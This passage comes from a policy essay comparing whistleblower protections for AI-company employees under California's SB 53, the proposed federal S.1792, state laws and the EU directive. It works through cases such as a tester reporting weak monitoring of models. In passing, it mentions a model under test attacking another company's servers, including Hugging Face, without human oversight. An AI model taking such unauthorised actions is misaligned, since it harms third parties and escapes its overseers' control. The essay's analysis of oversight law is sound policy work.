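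An earlier dismissal at OpenAI shows how a case could fail before the company had to prove anything. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is suspicious, but harm to children from a consumer product would rarely meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Unless the launch also broke some law, she would have had no protected report to base a claim on.

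A court may issue a temporary order before the full trial if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. It must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. This could help an employee who cannot wait for years the way the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett did. The company may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

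The section also lets a court award legal fees to an employee who wins, which gives lawyers some reason to take on a client who can't pay in advance. It does not specify compensation for lost salary or equity, so the employee would probably need to seek that under California's other employment laws. Companies that breach their safety duties can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can seek those fines.

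Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. This should give the public its first official information on how staff use the law. Individual employee reports are exempt from California's public-records law.

### How SB 53 would treat four people

An employee who emails executives about poor monitoring of models under test is probably covered if her job is testing models, and an executive above her is a permitted recipient. It is less certain that her message describes a danger the statute covers. A model's attack on another company's servers without human oversight is on the statute's list, but she would also need reasonable cause to believe that it could cause more than $1 billion in damage or injure more than 50 people. Before the attack on Hugging Face, a company could have disputed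 that she had reasonable cause.

Her position would be stronger if the company's framework promised to monitor such tests, because she could then report a violation. Either way, the law would protect her from punishment but would not require anyone to act on the email. SB 53 does not forbid executives from putting the schedule first, which is what the two OpenAI employees complained about.

An employee who takes the same concern to a private evaluator such as METR has much less protection, because METR is not a government authority and has no authority over her. If her company has told staff to talk to METR, as Anthropic has, she can cite that permission, but it comes from the company, not the statute. In September 2026, California set up a system for certifying independent AI evaluators (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This may give evaluators more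 official standing, but SB 53 as enacted does not list them as recipients of protected disclosures.

She could protect herself somewhat by reporting to her manager or the attorney general first. If the company then fired her, it might claim that it did so only because she had talked to METR. If she could show that her protected report had contributed to the decision, the company would have to prove its claim with clear and convincing evidence.

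SB 53 gives almost no protection to someone who resigns and gives the public a general warning. The public is not a permitted recipient, and an opinion about a company's direction does not disclose a specific danger or violation. The ban on restrictive contracts helps only in part, because it covers agreements that block reports to the listed recipients. A company could not use a non-disparagement clause to stop a covered employee from reporting to the attorney general, but the chapter does not stop it from using one against criticism in a newspaper. It is also unclear whether covered employees keep their protection after they leave, because the definition refers only to employees.

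Contractors seem to be unprotected, although AI companies often hire them to test models. LawAI's guide describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that covered contractors, but the enacted definition does not. A contractor could argue that she was legally an employee whatever her contract called her, and California courts sometimes look beyond the contract's wording, but she would have to win that argument before a court considered her warning.

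### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill before Congress would close several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

Under the US Senate bill, current and former employees and contractors in any job could report an AI-related violation of federal law, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the OpenAI executive who raised child-safety concerns would have had a much better claim under the Senate bill.

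The bill would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal the most advanced AI systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about spies fits this description closely. But he says OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was a different document, which he had sent to outside researchers. The bill would not protect that disclosure.

Under the bill, staff could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem. It would not cover reports to the press or private evaluators. It would make any waiver of these rights unenforceable, including agreements to take disputes to private arbitration, which many companies use to avoid court.

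An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department did not decide within 180 days. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) highlights the bill's six-year limit for filing a claim, but that limit applies to the later lawsuit. The bill takes its rules for the initial complaint from an aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days, so an employee who waited four months could be too late.

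If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. If her salary was $400,000 and she was out of work for two years, double back pay would come to $1.6 million. If she had also forfeited $5 million of unvested equity, what she recovered for it would depend on whether the court treated vesting as part of her pay, as a separate loss, or as something that returned with her seniority. The bill does not mention equity, which is often most of what a researcher stands to lose. It also offers no rewards like those the SEC pays.

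Grassley tried in late September 2026 to get the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but Legal 500 still described it as pending on 5 November. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators stopped two AI safety bills from using a fast track that month.

One of the bill's two other possible routes has been the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to it. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. But the Senate failed to start debating the defence bill in July and still had not begun by early November, when MeriTalk published *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

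The other route was the Great American AI Act, a draft with its own whistleblower protections. Its sponsors later split it into separate bills. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), one sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped to recombine them for a vote in December. His co-sponsor's office said the package would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so staff could lose some state protection if Congress passed the package without an equally strong replacement.

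Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the outgoing Congress does not pass S.1792 before its term ends in early January, the bill's supporters will have to reintroduce it. The change of majority need not hurt its prospects, because it has sponsors in both parties and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 organisations wrote in its favour.

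### New York, Illinois and Europe

Illinois already protects any employee who discloses information in the good-faith belief that it concerns a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. The law applies in every industry, so a safety researcher there would not have to prove that her job is covered. New York's general whistleblower law also covers substantial and specific dangers, and it protects former employees and many individual contractors. Workers in New York must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body. Both laws offer little protection to researchers who work in San Francisco.

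The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including former staff, contractors and job applicants. They can report inside the company or to a public authority. The employer must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and say what it has done within about three months. If the employer then takes action that harms the whistleblower, it must prove that it did so for reasons unrelated to the report.

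The directive also goes further than the American laws by protecting some public disclosures. A whistleblower may go to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if she has good reason to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. However, the information must concern a breach of EU law or conduct that defeats that law's purpose, so the directive does not easily cover warnings about dangers that are lawful.

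The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, has an encrypted online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can use it anonymously, and officials can reply with questions. A researcher in California could presumably use it to report on a model sold in Europe, but she would have trouble using European employment protection against her American employer. DeepMind's London staff are also outside the EU, but British law protects certain reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, even where no other rule has been broken.

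| Question | SB 53 | S.1792, if passed | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover contractors? | Apparently not | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover former staff? | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover a danger that breaks no rule? | Only a catastrophic one | Yes, if substantial and specific | Mostly not |
| Can staff go to a government body? | Attorney general or a federal authority | Regulators, law enforcement or Congress | National authorities and EU bodies |
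| Can staff go to the press? | No | No | In some circumstances |

### Should the law protect reports of lawful danger?

The main argument for protecting reports that don't identify a broken law is that law lags behind technology. Bullock and Arnold use the example of Napster, the music-sharing service that started in 1999. Its legality was unclear at first, and courts did not settle the legal position of its successors until 2005. An AI company could train and replace several generations of models in that time. An employee who had to identify a broken law before speaking would need to guess how a court might rule years later.

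Federal employees have been protected for decades when they report dangers that break no law, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required them to show that a catastrophe was coming. Koch founded the campaign group AIWI, but the legal precedents do not depend on his group's views. Bullock and Arnold point out that some prominent opponents of AI regulation, including the investor Martin Casado, have reacted well to whistleblower bills. Such bills do not stop a company from training or selling a model.

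Companies worry mainly about losing trade secrets. SB 53 and S.1792 address most of this concern by protecting only disclosures to officials and people inside the company. Neither would protect an employee who gave a model's design to a competitor or published it.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity may therefore not cover an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. S.1792 protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, so a company could argue that disclosing the secret was unlawful and the employee was unprotected. The employee could reply that the bill defines a failure to respond to serious danger as an "AI violation". Congress could avoid this argument by extending the immunity to the reports of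 danger that the bill protects.

The risk of mistaken alarms is a less serious objection, because a protected report does not delay a release. It goes to someone who can investigate it, ignore it or find that the employee was wrong. The employee must also have reasonable grounds and describe a specific danger, which should exclude most speculation. Reviewing reports would take some of officials' time, and few agencies have enough experts to judge a technical report quickly. LawAI therefore recommends that one office receive the reports. S.1792 does not create such an office, so some reports could go to people who don't understand them.

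The worry that some staff would misuse the protection is harder to dismiss. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could report a danger first and then claim retaliation. Because the company would need clear and convincing evidence, it might keep a bad employee to avoid the lawsuit. A company with good records should usually be able to defend itself, especially if it began criticizing her work before she made the report. But the rule would still burden employers, especially smaller ones.

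On balance, the federal bill's standard seems better than SB 53's, because a tester can judge whether a model is giving dangerous help much more easily than estimate whether the damage will exceed $1 billion. Both measures send the information to a small set of recipients, so the federal bill's lower threshold adds little risk to trade secrets.

### What the companies' own policies add

SB 53 requires large AI developers to have an anonymous reporting process with monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all appear to be large enough to be covered. But the law does not require them to publish their reporting policies, so outsiders may be unable to check who investigates a complaint or whether the employee can appeal.

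The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares companies on whistleblowing, among other things. For the July 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on 33 indicators in six areas, and a panel of independent experts gave each company a letter grade in each area. OpenAI was then the only one of the seven companies graded to have published its full whistleblowing policy, but it received a C overall, while Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. The overall grade is a poor guide to whether staff can safely complain, because only a few of the indicators concerned whistleblowing.

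Anthropic released part of its own policy that December. The reporting process in its Responsible Scaling Policy covers breaches of that policy, including some that would not endanger 50 people. It is broader than SB 53 in that respect, but the investigators work for Anthropic.

OpenAI's promise to respect legally protected disclosures helps someone who goes to a regulator, but her protection still depends on how the law defines such disclosures. The promise also doesn't specify how much she may say to METR, the question that mattered in October 2026.

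Google and Meta publish general codes of conduct that explain how to report misconduct of any kind, from fraud to harassment. According to the July 2025 index, neither they nor xAI had published a full whistleblowing policy. Before raising a concern, an employee at any of the three would benefit from asking for the written rules, especially on who will read the complaint and whether those readers work under the person it is about.

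A published policy can also help an employee in court. If the company fired her after skipping an independent investigation that the policy promised, her lawyer could use that as evidence that the stated reason for firing her was a pretext. A promise that staff have never seen in writing is much harder to use this way.

### Where an employee can get help

An employee often needs advice before she knows whether she has anything to report. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without sending confidential information. A researcher might ask whether a certain kind of monitoring is normal for a cyber test. The answer could show her that her concern is serious, or keep her from risking her job over a misunderstanding.

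Psst.org, a nonprofit, offers an encrypted "digital safe" where insiders can leave information before deciding whether to go further. Its legal team can connect people who have deposited similar concerns, which could help staff who, like the Boeing employees, don't know about each other's concerns. Two people who come forward together are harder to dismiss as disgruntled than one person alone, although a company may still be able to identify them.

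Other groups have helped whistleblowers in many industries. The Signals Network offers legal referrals and support with safety and mental health. The Government Accountability Project and the National Whistleblower Center have long experience with American whistleblower law, and both have endorsed S.1792. They can explain whom an employee can report to under the law's protection, and she would do better to learn this before she sends an email.

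Supporting whistleblowers does not by itself make any of these groups a permitted recipient under SB 53. If an employee uploads a model's design to an outside service, her company may treat the upload as a leak even if nobody at the service opens the file. A lawyer is usually a safer first contact, since the trade-secret immunity covers confidential disclosures to an attorney about a suspected violation. If she suspects a danger but no violation, she should describe the problem in general terms and get the lawyer's advice before sharing any documents.
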